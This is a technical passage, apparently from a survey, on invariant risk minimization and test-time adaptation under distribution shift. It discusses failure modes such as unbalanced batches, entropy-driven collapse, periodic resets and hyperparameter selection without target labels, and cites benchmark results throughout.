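Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, changed one property of Colored MNIST at a time. They first varied the difference between the two training domains in how reliably colour predicts the label, keeping the average reliability the same. IRMv1 beat ERM whenever the domains differed at all, and beat chance once the difference reached five percentage points. As the difference grew, its accuracy approached that of a network trained on greyscale images.

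The next experiment also varied the reliability of shape between the domains. When it differed by five points, IRMv1 still reached 70.4% accuracy. At ten points, shape varied as much as colour, and accuracy fell to about 50%. Beyond that, colour was the more stable cue, so IRMv1 increasingly relied on it and its test accuracy dropped towards ERM's. The penalty therefore favours whichever feature varies less between the training domains, which is the right feature only if it also stays stable when the model is used.

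Increasing the number of training domains from two to ten made little difference, with accuracy going from 70.1% to 68.4%. This agrees with the linear theory, since the task has only one spurious feature. Other changes mattered more:

| Task | ERM | IRMv1 | Without the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape more reliable than colour, 25% label noise | 61.6% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| Shape more reliable than colour, no label noise | 92.7% | 91.0% | 97.9% |
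| Five classes, each with its own colour | 41.0% | 62.0% | 71.7% |
| Ten classes, each with its own colour | 39.2% | 58.6% | 71.9% |
| Sentences labelled positive or negative, with final punctuation as the spurious feature | 30.4% | 61.4% | 61.5% |

IRMv1 works on text here, although Choe and colleagues used labels from the reversed test domain to choose its hyperparameters. Its advantage shrinks as the number of classes grows. In the version without label noise, it is slightly less accurate than ERM despite training for 20 times as many steps. ERM is about five points less accurate than the network trained without colour, so the spurious feature still lowers accuracy, and the penalty doesn't prevent this. Choe and colleagues suggest that because shape was so reliable, the difference in colour between the domains gave IRMv1 too little signal.

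### Why a perfect fit removes the penalty

Overfitting offers another explanation for that result. In practice, IRMv1 computes its penalty on the training examples. For squared error, the gradient in a domain with $n$ examples is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\varphi(x_i)-y_i)\,\varphi(x_i)$$

If the network reproduces every training label, each bracket is zero, so the penalty is zero in every domain, whatever features the network uses. For example, a large network could learn to associate grass with cows and sand with camels, and memorize the few cows on sand as exceptions. Its training loss and penalty would both be zero, but it would misclassify a new cow on sand as a camel.

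With cross-entropy, the penalty gets close to zero but never reaches it. Let $m$ be the logit times the label, so that a confident correct prediction has a large positive $m$. Each example contributes $-m/(1+e^m)$ to the gradient. If $m$ is 10 for every example, the squared gradient is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. Even with a penalty weight of 10,000, this adds only 0.002 to the loss.

Colored MNIST largely hides this problem. The network that Choe and colleagues used has about 167,000 weights and was trained on 50,000 images, so it may well be able to memorize them. But they normally trained it for only 500 steps, and with noisy labels and two classes, ERM still misclassified more than a tenth of the training images, which left errors for the penalty to act on. Without label noise, ERM and IRMv1 both classified over 98% of the training images correctly, and IRMv1 had no advantage. Large networks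 trained on cleanly labelled photographs are usually in this situation.

V-REx has the same weakness, because risks that are all zero are also equal. Both repairs, IRM games and MRI-v1, have it too. In an IRM game, no classifier can lower its loss by changing once the classifiers' average fits every training example. Under MRI-v1 with labels of +1 and −1, a perfect fit makes $\mathbb{E}[oy]$ equal to 1 in every domain. Stopping early or using a smaller network can keep these penalties active, but may also prevent the network from learning the invariant features well.

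### Where the errors arise

A low score in a new domain doesn't show whether the extractor or the classifier is at fault. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, separate the two by training extra classifiers on the finished features, using labels from the new domain. They compare four error rates. Suppose a model has an error of 2% on the training domains and 20% on the new one. A classifier fitted to the new domain alone has an error of 5% there, and one fitted to all the domains together has an error of 9%. The 20% then splits into four parts:

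- 2 points from failing to fit the training domains;
- 3 points from features that don't separate the classes in the new domain;
- 4 points from features that separate them differently in different domains;
- 11 points from choosing the wrong classifier when a better common one existed.

Galstyan and colleagues also measured invariance, but defined it differently from IRM. They count features as invariant if a classifier can't use them to predict which domain an example came from.

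Their version of Colored MNIST gives each digit a new random colour in every domain. Nearly all the algorithms, including ERM, made the training domains indistinguishable, but the new domains remained easy to recognize. The features still separated the digits within each domain, so the error came from the last two parts and usually exceeded 80%. Only a method that directly penalizes statistical dependence between features and domains made the new domains indistinguishable too, and only at the right penalty weight, where its error fell to 9%.

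On Camelyon17, the better models' largest source of error was features that didn't separate tumour from healthy tissue at the new hospital. Making the hospitals harder to tell apart didn't help. As training went on, even ERM's features became less specific to each hospital, and their ability to separate the classes at a new hospital became erratic. Galstyan and colleagues say the causal link between the two changes is unclear.

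They then kept the features fixed, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels, and trained only the last layer.

| Method | Features | Error, validation hospital | Error, test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Trained from random weights | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| ERM | Pretrained and fixed | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| ERM without weight decay | Pretrained and fixed | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| Group DRO | Pretrained and fixed | 14.0% | 7.8% |
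| IRM | Pretrained and fixed | 14.7% | 8.1% |

Fixed features reduced ERM's error at the test hospital by 21 points, but the result in the first row also came from a different network, so pretraining and architecture may account for much of the gain. With the same features, IRM did slightly worse than ERM, and turning off weight decay (a penalty on large weights) helped more than either special objective. IRM is meant to learn a feature extractor, but here it could adjust only the last layer. The comparison therefore shows that IRM didn't choose a better classifier for good features, but doesn't test whether it could have learned better features itself.

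## Whether unlabelled inputs show a model how to change

IRM uses labelled domains to find which features are stable. TTA gets no labels from the new domain, so it can learn about that domain only from the inputs, which sometimes don't show how the model should change.

### Same inputs, opposite labels

The characters written by Anna and Carla had the same distribution but opposite labels, so a method that uses only unlabelled inputs makes the same update for both writers. If the updated model is right on a share $a$ of Anna's characters, it is right on $1-a$ of Carla's. Compared with the source model, it therefore loses as much accuracy with one writer as it gains with the other, and neither a better loss function nor more inputs can change this.

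Real domains rarely reverse every label, but milder versions of the problem remain. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) assumes that some simple feature predicts the label in both the training and the test domain, and shows that labelled training data plus unlabelled test data may not be enough to identify it. Suppose, in the cow example, that every training cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, while the test photographs contain all four combinations. Shape and landscape both predict the training labels perfectly, and the unlabelled test photographs would be the same whichever one determines the labels.

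Users can't check the result without labels either. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that estimating a classifier's accuracy in a new domain is impossible without an assumption about the shift, even with full knowledge of the training distribution and the distribution of the test inputs. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) has a similar result for models that list several possible labels to be fairly sure of including the right one. A rule that works for every labelling consistent with the data must list more labels than necessary for some of those labellings.

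TTA therefore rests on an assumption about how inputs and labels change together. Covariate shift is one such assumption, but it determines the labels only for inputs that could also have occurred in training, which excludes most pictures with severe noise or fog. For those, batch-normalization adaptation relies on the shift affecting all classes in the same way and on the batch having the usual mix of classes. Entropy minimization relies on the classes still forming separate clusters that lie mostly on the correct side of the model's decision boundary. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports no universal theoretical guarantee, only results for particular settings. For example, when the data in each of two classes follow a bell curve, a model that trains on a certain kind of soft label can approach the best predictor, while one that trains on its own guesses as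 if they were certain can fail.

### Harm without any corruption

The assumption about the mix of classes can fail when nothing is wrong with the pictures. Take the earlier network with a single feature, centred at +1 for class A and −1 for class B, with a standard deviation of 1. It predicts class A when the feature is above 0 and is right 84.1% of the time. Now suppose that 90% of a large batch belongs to class A. The batch average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Batch-normalization adaptation subtracts it, which moves the centre of class A to +0.2 and that of class B to −1.8. The network then gets 57.9% of class A and 96.4% of class B right, for an overall accuracy of

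$$0.9 \times 0.579 + 0.1 \times 0.964 = 0.618$$

Accuracy drops from 84.1% to 61.8%, although both classes look exactly as they did in training. (The layer also divides by the batch's standard deviation, but that doesn't change which values are above 0.) If the whole batch belongs to class A, accuracy drops to 50%.

A new camera that adds 0.8 to every value in a balanced batch would produce the same average, and in that case the subtraction would be correct.

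| Why the batch average is 0.8 | Source model | After subtracting the average | Best possible threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera adds 0.8, classes are balanced | 77.2% | 84.1% | 84.1%, at +0.8 |
| 90% of the batch is class A | 84.1% | 61.8% | 93.0%, at −1.10 |

In the second case the threshold should go down, because a doubtful picture is probably an A. Subtracting the average effectively raises it to 0.8 in both cases. The unlabelled values have a variance of 2 in the first batch and 1.36 in the second. A method given the spread of each class could use this difference, but the normalization layer only uses the variance to rescale the values.

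Very small batches lower accuracy even when the classes are equally common. In a batch of two, one value is always above the average and the other below, so the network always gives the two pictures different labels. Half the time the pictures belong to the same class, and the network gets exactly one right. When they belong to different classes, it gets both right with a probability of 92.1% and both wrong otherwise. Its average accuracy is therefore 71.1%.

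### Sorted, tiny and mixed batches

Unbalanced batches are common outside benchmarks. A car's camera records mostly other cars on a motorway and more pedestrians in a city, and a sleeping person's motion sensor records the same activity for hours. In the SAR study, Niu and colleagues ran Tent on pictures sorted by class, on pictures given one at a time, and on a mixture of 15 corruptions. The table gives average accuracy at the highest severity of ImageNet-C.

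| Network | Source model | Tent, sorted by class | Tent, one picture per batch | Tent, mixed corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normalizes over the batch | 18.0% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, normalizes each picture | 30.6% | 22.0% | 21.5% | 13.4% |
| Vision transformer, normalizes each picture | 29.9% | 47.3% | 47.7% | 16.5% |

Tent raised the accuracy of the first kind of network from 18.0% to 42.6% when the pictures were shuffled and came from one corruption at a time. With one picture per batch, the network's accuracy is 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes.

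Normalizing each picture separately avoids the failure in the unbalanced example, because the other pictures in the batch no longer affect the averages. It clearly helps the transformer, but the second ResNet still does worse than its source model in all three tests, so the entropy steps must also lower accuracy. The transformer's average accuracy also hides failures on particular corruptions. With pictures sorted by class, its accuracy rose from 47.4% to 69.3% in fog but fell from 26.3% to 12.0% in frost. The mixed stream contained 750,000 pictures, far more than the other streams, so its length may explain some of the lost accuracy there.

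*Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how the entropy steps go wrong when inputs arrive sorted by class. In the paper's drawing, the first two batches contain only red points. Each step makes the model more confident about those points by moving its boundary away from them. When a batch of green points arrives, the boundary has already passed them and the model labels them red. In an experiment on sorted pictures, accuracy collapsed at two of three learning rates, but the entropy curves were not a usable warning sign. With settings chosen for a different kind of stream, Tent's accuracy was up to 66 points below the source model's.

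Their own method, LAME, leaves the network unchanged and corrects only its answers. If the network gives picture $i$ the probability $q_{ik}$ of belonging to class $k$, LAME repeatedly computes new probabilities

$$z_{ik} \;\propto\; q_{ik}\,\exp\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,z_{jk}\Big)$$

where $w_{ij}$ measures how similar the features of pictures $i$ and $j$ are. Suppose the network gives a picture a 40% probability of being a cow and 60% of being a camel, and the similar pictures in the batch, with a total weight of 1, are almost certainly cows. One step raises the probability of a cow to 64%. This uses the lopsided batch in the right direction, as in the example where the threshold should have gone down.

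Over seven test scenarios, an unadapted ResNet-50 averaged 52.1% accuracy, Tent 49.7% and LAME 55.7%. LAME gained 6.7 points on average on ordered streams but didn't help on shuffled, balanced ones. *Distribution Alignment for Fully Test-Time Adaptation with Dynamic Online Data Streams* (2024) found that LAME did well when the ordering was strong but fell below the baseline when it was weaker.

The problem also appears in ordered streams from actual use. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) compared methods on shuffled and ordered versions of CIFAR-10-C, driving sequences with added rain, and two sets of sensor recordings from people's daily lives. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

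| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, ordered | Driving (KITTI) | Body sensors (HARTH) | Phone sensors (ExtraSensory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 42.3% | 42.3% | 12.3% | 62.6% | 50.2% |
| Batch-normalization adaptation | 21.6% | 73.4% | 35.4% | 68.6% | 56.0% |
| Tent | 18.8% | 76.4% | 39.6% | 64.1% | 56.0% |
| CoTTA | 17.8% | 75.5% | 35.4% | 68.7% | 56.0% |
| LAME | 44.1% | 36.2% | 11.3% | 61.0% | 50.7% |
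| NOTE | 20.1% | 21.1% | 10.9% | 51.0% | 45.4% |

Tent halved the error on shuffled pictures but more than tripled it on the drive. CoTTA's safeguards against gradual drift didn't help, because recomputing the averages from each batch alone caused most of the damage. Larger batches reduced the harm for most methods because they contained a better mix of classes.

NOTE avoids the problem in two ways. Its normalization layer keeps the stored averages unless a picture's own average differs from them by more than chance would explain, in which case it corrects only for the excess. NOTE also learns from a memory of 64 pictures, which it keeps balanced according to the model's predictions. Either part alone brought the error on ordered CIFAR-10-C below 28%. But Gong and colleagues put the normalization layer into the network during training, so NOTE cannot be applied to just any finished model.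 With the layer alone, the error was 24.6%, so much of the advantage over the source model comes from changing that model.

### Why entropy minimization first helps and then harms

Entropy minimization can stop helping after a while, even when the batches are shuffled and balanced. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) used Tent to adapt a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps on many corrupted versions of ImageNet. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, and the turning point varied between datasets.

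The early gains could come from reinforcing guesses that were already right. To test this, the researchers took photographs with a medium level of noise and removed the 45% that the source model classified correctly. Adapting on the rest still raised accuracy on separate pictures by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points when nothing was removed. The gain was still 7.9 points when they removed every picture whose true label was among the model's top ten guesses. Chen and colleagues also found some gains when they adapted only on misclassified pictures, though Tent did badly there on average.

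Press and colleagues then looked at where the pictures lie in feature space, using 16 broad classes. Their first measure, the silhouette score, compares a picture's average distance $a$ from its own cluster with its distance $b$ from the nearest other cluster:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score is near 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. The second measure, shift distance, pairs each cluster of test pictures with a class and computes the distance from the cluster's centre to that class's average features on clean photographs.

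The silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases in both phases, so entropy minimization keeps tightening the clusters even while accuracy falls. The shift distance, which measures how far the clusters move, stayed nearly constant in the first phase and grew in the second. The more it grew, the more accuracy fell (a correlation of −0.79).

This makes sense because Tent leaves the final classifier fixed, so the class boundaries stay where they were after training. Pulling scattered pictures into a tight cluster near the old centre of their class brings more of them inside the right boundary. But if the whole cluster later drifts across a boundary, the model misclassifies every picture in it with high confidence. The correlations don't explain what starts the drift.

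Press and colleagues also used these changes to estimate accuracy without labels. They count how many of 1,000 pictures get a different predicted label during adaptation, giving more weight to predictions that were confident at the start, and convert the total into an accuracy with a curve fitted on known datasets. Over 23 datasets, the estimates were off by 5.75 points on average. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the method relies on new shifts behaving like the known ones. It would give the same estimate for two domains with the same pictures and opposite labels.

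### Millions of pictures without a reset

The second phase may start too late to show up in an ordinary benchmark. The usual continual test joins the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C into one stream of 750,000 pictures. *RDumb* introduced a stream ten times as long, in which one corruption gradually gives way to another, such as fog to rain. Every picture has two corruptions, and the severity of each changes in steps of a quarter of a level. The researchers tested 463 million corrupted pictures in advance to choose severities that keep the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 roughly constant, at 34% in the easy version, 17% in the medium one and 2% in the hard one. A fall in accuracy during a run is therefore due to the adaptation, not to harder pictures.

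Each version has nine runs, with three speeds of change and three orders of corruptions. A run of 7.5 million pictures takes about 117,000 batches of 64. The table gives average accuracy for a ResNet-50.

| Method | Usual stream | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Batch-normalization adaptation | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
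| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA without its penalty | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent, CoTTA and three other methods had lower average accuracy than the source model on all three long versions, although CoTTA had been 16 points above it on the usual stream. The paper calls any fall below the source model a collapse, whether or not the predictions concentrate on a few classes. Batch-normalization adaptation, which carries nothing over from one batch to the next, stayed above the source model throughout.

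The RDumb method is EATA without its penalty, plus a reset to the source model after every 1,000 batches. On the medium version, the resets alone raise accuracy from 1.1% to 38.9%. Resetting sacrifices little accuracy because the model adapts quickly. Without resets, accuracy on each of a set of test corruptions peaked after about 12,500 pictures, or 200 batches, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. The exact interval also has little effect on accuracy. On held-out corruptions, resetting every 500 to 2,000 batches gave accuracies between 46.0% and 46.7%.

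EATA is the only elaborate method that stayed above the source model on every stream in the table, but it didn't do so with every network. With a vision transformer on the medium version, it scored 38.5%, below the source model's 42.0%, while RDumb scored 50.2%. Across nine networks on that version, RDumb beat EATA on seven and nearly tied it on the other two.

RDumb's advantage was smaller on the hard version, where EATA did better with four of the nine networks. With one transformer, both methods had lower accuracy than the source model, at 8.0% for RDumb and 8.6% for EATA against 9.3%. A reset can't help if adaptation does harm within the first 1,000 batches. The comparison may be slightly unfair to EATA, because the researchers estimated its penalty from the corrupted stream instead of from clean pictures. Still, a periodic reset matched or beat much more complex methods in most of these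 tests.

A linear example in the same paper shows that accuracy can rise and then fall even without a deep network. Two classes of points are centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so only the horizontal direction separates them. The shift rotates the points slightly and adds noise, most of it roughly vertical. The model is a batch-normalization layer followed by logistic regression, and Tent adjusts only the layer's two scales. With moderate noise, accuracy rises and stays high. When the noise setting for the main direction is raised from 4 to 25, accuracy rises at first, then falls as Tent moves past the good solution to one that relies on the noise.

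Entropy minimization can favor strong noise over a useful signal because the noise produces larger logits. Leaving normalization aside, suppose a clean signal is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A model that multiplies this signal by 2 is always right and has an entropy of 0.37. A model that instead multiplies pure noise with a standard deviation of 5 by 2 is right only half the time, but its logits are usually far from zero, so its average entropy, which is the quantity Tent minimizes, is only about 0.13.

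The adjusted scales also keep growing, in the example and in a ResNet-50 on the medium stream. In the ResNet this growth became noticeable only well after accuracy had collapsed, so it would not have served as a warning.

### Why ten classes are safer than a thousand

Results look much more favourable in Guha Majumdar and Saha's study of 75 CIFAR-10-C conditions, where Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average and lowered it in only a few, mostly mild conditions. On the hardest condition, severe impulse noise, Tent raised accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0%. The losses in the mild conditions were small, such as 1.1 points for Tent and 0.8 for batch-normalization adaptation on slightly brightened pictures. When there is almost no shift, the stored averages are already accurate, and both methods replace them with noisier ones computed from 200 pictures. Tent's entropy steps can then lower accuracy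 slightly more.

Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran the methods through 256 batches of six severe corruptions without a reset, and no method collapsed. Tent scored 74.4% on the first block of Gaussian noise and 76.4% when the noise returned 160 batches later.

A stream of 256 batches is less than 1/400 as long as a run in *RDumb*, but length can't be the whole explanation, because *RDumb* also reports that Tent did not collapse on CIFAR-10-C after 100 million pictures at the highest severity. The dataset seems to matter more. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and the source model in the 2026 study classified 56.5% of the most severely corrupted pictures correctly. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the source model gets 18.0% right on the usual stream. CIFAR-100-C, where Tent's error had climbed steeply within 15 corruptions, lies between them in number of classes. These comparisons don't separate the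 effect of fewer classes from the effect of a more accurate source model.

Even with only ten classes, Tent did worse than the source model on the ordered version of CIFAR-10-C and on the version with gradually changing severity. The 2026 study supports using Tent when the pictures are shuffled, there are few classes, and the source model is right fairly often. Tent's assumptions are also most plausible in that setting.

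EATA gave almost the same results as batch-normalization adaptation in that study, with an average difference of 0.09 points. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that its filters left it little to learn from. A calculation supports this. One filter rejects a picture if the cosine similarity between its predicted probabilities and the average of earlier predictions is above 0.05. When that average is spread evenly over $K$ classes, the similarity is at least $1/\sqrt{K}$. For 1,000 classes this minimum is 0.03, so confident predictions can pass. For ten classes it is 0.32, so the filter rejects every picture once the average is roughly balanced. EATA's good safety record in this study is therefore little evidence of how it behaves when it is learning.

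### Bias before adaptation begins

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace collapse to the source model's predictions before the first update. A shift can push part of one class's cluster across the fixed decision boundary into another's, so the model predicts the second class too often, which they call prediction bias. Entropy minimization then treats the merged images as one cluster and tightens it, so the model predicts the dominant class even more often.

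They trained a network on tissue images from one hospital in Camelyon17 and adapted it to two others. They also adapted an ImageNet network to severe fog. The table shows how often each network predicted one particular class.

| Test domain | Class | True share | Predicted before adaptation | Predicted after entropy minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
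| Hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-C, severe fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Entropy minimization almost removed a moderate bias at hospital 4, but at hospital 5, where the bias was strong, it produced a model that never detects a tumour. In the fog, the network classified a quarter of all pictures as geysers before adaptation, perhaps because fog looks like steam, and nearly all of them afterwards. Unbalanced batch averages can't be the cause, because these networks normalize each picture separately.

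Tent raised the ResNet's average accuracy over all pairs of hospitals from 87.4% to 87.9%, but on a substantial fraction of the pairs accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing.

The remedy that Nielen and colleagues propose, DSBR, gives every predicted class equal influence on the update. It multiplies each picture's entropy by

$$\frac{1}{K\,\hat P(\hat y)}$$

where $\hat P(\hat y)$ is a running estimate of how often the model predicts that picture's class. At hospital 5, a "normal" prediction would start with a weight of 0.59 and a "tumour" prediction with a weight of 3.33, so each class would supply half of the total weight. DSBR raised average accuracy on the hospital pairs to 96.5% and did not collapse on any of them. Because correcting the bias prevented collapse, the experiment is stronger evidence for their explanation than the table alone. The gains on the other medical data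 were smaller: 3.3 points over the source ResNet on both a second set of tissue images and mammograms, and 1.1 points on brain scans, where Tent did slightly better.

DSBR makes its own assumption, that the classes should have equal influence. This suits Camelyon17, where half the images contain tumour. When ImageNet-C pictures arrived sorted by class, DSBR with its default setting scored 42.2% on a vision transformer, compared with 53.0% for Tent, although a slower running average raised DSBR's score to 56.2%. At a screening clinic where 85% of the tissue is normal, a model that predicts "normal" 85% of the time may have no bias. The predicted shares are the same as at hospital 5, so distinguishing the two situations requires some labels or outside knowledge of how common tumours are.

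## Whether the methods can be tuned and run without target labels

Nearly every method discussed so far has settings, such as IRMv1's penalty weight or Tent's learning rate, and a bad choice can make the method lower accuracy instead of raising it. Engineers normally try several settings and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out labelled data, a step called model selection. Under distribution shift, they would need labels from the new domain to do this reliably, and they don't have them yet.

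Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard an algorithm as incomplete if its inventors don't say how to choose its settings. They call this choice a learning problem "at least as hard as fitting the model", because it too relies on an assumption about how the new domain relates to the old ones.

### Three selection rules

DomainBed includes three rules:

- **Training-domain validation.** Set aside part of each training domain, pool these parts, and keep the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.
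- **Leave one domain out.** For each setting, train one model per training domain without using that domain, and measure the model's accuracy on it. Then retrain on all the training domains with the setting that has the best average. This assumes that training and test domains come from one common distribution over domains.
- **Oracle.** Keep the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow one look per setting, 20 in all, and no early stopping. They don't consider the result a valid benchmark score.

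The rules make the most difference on Colored MNIST. The table gives test accuracy in the 2020 preprint for each choice of test domain.

| Selection rule | Method | Colour agrees in 90% | Colour agrees in 80% | Colour agrees in 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | ERM | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
| Training domains | IRM | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% | 51.8% |
| Leave one out | ERM | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% | 34.2% |
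| Leave one out | IRM | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | ERM | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% | 58.5% |
| Oracle | IRM | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 70.2% |

The 66.9% in the original IRM paper is for the reversed domain alone, so it is not comparable with these averages. The closest figure here is IRM's 65.2% with oracle selection, and that result accounts for IRM's entire 11.7-point lead over ERM. Without test labels, IRM scores 10% in the reversed domain, the same as ERM, so its advantage is large only when the settings are chosen using test labels.

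The other two rules fail because they validate on data in which colour predicts the label better than shape does. When the reversed domain is the test domain, colour predicts the label correctly in 85% of the pooled validation data and shape in only 75%, so training-domain validation rejects the models in which the penalty has worked. Leaving one domain out doesn't help, because colour is right 80% of the time in one held-out domain and 90% in the other. It also leaves IRMv1 with a single training domain and no other to compare it with.

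In the first two columns, leaving one domain out causes a different problem, because one of the two training domains is the reversed one. A model that learns to follow colour in either training domain is right only 10% or 20% of the time in the other. A model that has learned nothing scores 50%, so the rule selects it instead. The scores between 46% and 50% suggest that the rule often chose settings that produce such models.

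Training-domain validation is arguably biased against IRM, since ignoring a spurious feature is supposed to lower accuracy in the training domains. If so, IRM needs a different selection rule, but the obvious candidates have problems. Selecting by the training objective, including the penalty, doesn't work when the penalty weight is one of the settings, because objectives with different weights are not comparable. Krueger and colleagues suggested choosing the settings on a separate dataset, which works only if the two datasets are related. Someone who has labels from the new domain can use oracle selection, but could also train on those labels and might then not need IRM.

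Test labels don't help IRM much on ordinary images either. With oracle selection, IRM still averages 1.8 points lower in accuracy than ERM across DomainBed's other six datasets.

### A learning rate that repairs and one that ruins

People who use TTA often have no labelled data at all, not even from the training domains. The two-class network from the discussion of Tent shows what depends on the choice. A new camera had shifted its logits from +4 and −4 to +7 and −1, and entropy minimization could adjust one offset added to every logit. An offset of −3 undoes the camera's effect. If the classes are equally common, two steps of gradient descent give:

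| Learning rate | Offset | Logits | Average entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 | 7, −1 | 0.29 | 100% |
| 0.1 | −0.02 | 6.98, −1.02 | 0.29 | 100% |
| 10 | −1.9 | 5.1, −2.9 | 0.12 | 100% |
| 100 | −18.2 | −11.2, −19.2 | 0.0001 | 50% |

The lowest learning rate achieves almost nothing, and the next one gets much of the way to −3. The highest jumps past the good solution on the first step and ends with a model that puts every picture in class B. That model has by far the lowest entropy, so anyone who chose the learning rate by entropy would pick it.

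In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) used TTAB, a benchmark of ten TTA methods, many kinds of shift and two evaluation protocols, to look for such problems. They found it extremely difficult to select settings because each update starts from the model that earlier batches produced. A learning rate or number of steps that suits the first batches can therefore still ruin the model later.

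They also found that the benefit of TTA varies greatly with the quality and properties of the source model. *MIRA* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides a small example. On ImageNet-C images with severe snow, four networks had accuracies between 13% and 22% before adaptation. Tent added 21 to 23 points to each, so the best source model was still the best afterwards.

Better tuning would not remove every failure. Even when TTAB used test labels to choose settings, none of the ten methods handled all the common kinds of shift. Correlation shift is particularly hard for entropy minimization. In the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, a source model that follows colour is wrong 90% of the time, and minimizing entropy would mostly make its colour-based predictions more confident. Batch-normalization adaptation has little to correct there, since both colours are about as common as before.

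### Substitutes for labels

Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, tested whether settings can be chosen using measures that don't require test labels. They ran seven methods on five datasets in batches of ten images. For most methods, they tried eight combinations of learning rate and momentum, with the highest learning rate 64 times the lowest. They tried eight more combinations for EATA and SAR because these methods have more settings.

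The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C, where the source model scores 18.0%. AdaContrast trains the whole network to give altered copies of a picture similar features and predictions. MEMO lowers the entropy of the average prediction over altered copies of one picture, then resets the model before the next picture.

| What chooses the settings | Tent | EATA | AdaContrast | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
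| Accuracy on labelled source pictures after adaptation | 28.0% | 28.9% | 33.3% | 24.2% |
| Accuracy on another corrupted dataset | 31.1% | 14.6% | 31.8% | 23.9% |
| Lowest entropy | 1.5% | 2.0% | 33.3% | 22.6% |
| Most consistent predictions for altered copies | 29.8% | 23.4% | 3.9% | 24.4% |
| Densest clusters of features | 28.0% | 19.3% | 31.8% | 23.4% |
| Accuracy on 100 labelled test pictures | 30.3% | 32.3% | 31.8% | 23.6% |
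| Nothing (the median setting) | 28.8% | 18.7% | 18.9% | 24.2% |
| All test labels (oracle) | 31.4% | 36.0% | 33.3% | 25.0% |

A quantity that a method already optimizes is a poor criterion for selecting its models. Selecting by entropy yields collapsed models for Tent and EATA, as in the two-class example, and selecting by consistency does the same for AdaContrast. Cygert and colleagues suggest using consistency for methods that minimize entropy and cluster density for methods that train for consistency. Averaged over the five datasets, this usually came within a few points of the oracle.

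The ranking of the methods also depends on the selection rule. EATA has the highest accuracy in the table with oracle selection, but it falls below the source model when its settings are chosen on CIFAR-100-C. It has more settings that can be chosen badly, and its similarity filter behaves differently with 100 classes than with 1,000. Across all the datasets, EATA ranked second and Tent sixth with oracle selection, yet Tent did better than EATA under four of the five rules that need no labels from the new domain. A benchmark that tunes every method on test labels favours methods with many settings, and the practice continues. *ADVMEM* (Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of video clips meant to be more realistic than earlier ones, and reports each method at its optimal settings after an extensive search.

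MEMO is the least sensitive to its settings because it carries nothing over from one image to the next. But it is about ten times slower than the other methods and improves accuracy less here.

Choosing settings with 100 labeled images usually gave accuracy within a point of the oracle's, though EATA fell 3.7 points short on ImageNet-C. The labels helped mostly by ruling out settings that made accuracy collapse. An accuracy estimated from 100 images has a standard error of up to five points, which is too large to separate two good settings but small enough to easily identify a model whose accuracy has dropped to 2%.

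On DomainNet-126, whose domains differ in picture style, six of the seven methods failed to beat the source model even with oracle selection. The source model scored 54.7%, compared with 52.2% for Tent, 54.4% for EATA and 54.0% for MEMO. Only AdaContrast did better, with 56.5%. The small batches probably contributed to the poor results. The best choice for the other six methods was not to adapt, but none of the label-free rules could select that option because they only compared adapted models with one another.

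Settings that work at first can also fail later in the stream. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the test data ten times, Tent scored 28.7% on CIFAR-100-C with settings chosen on another dataset, compared with 60.4% for the oracle's choice. In the ordinary test, the same rule had come within a point of the oracle, so a trial run on a short sample would not have revealed the failure. AdaContrast with settings chosen by cluster density fell to 7.4% on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of ImageNet objects.

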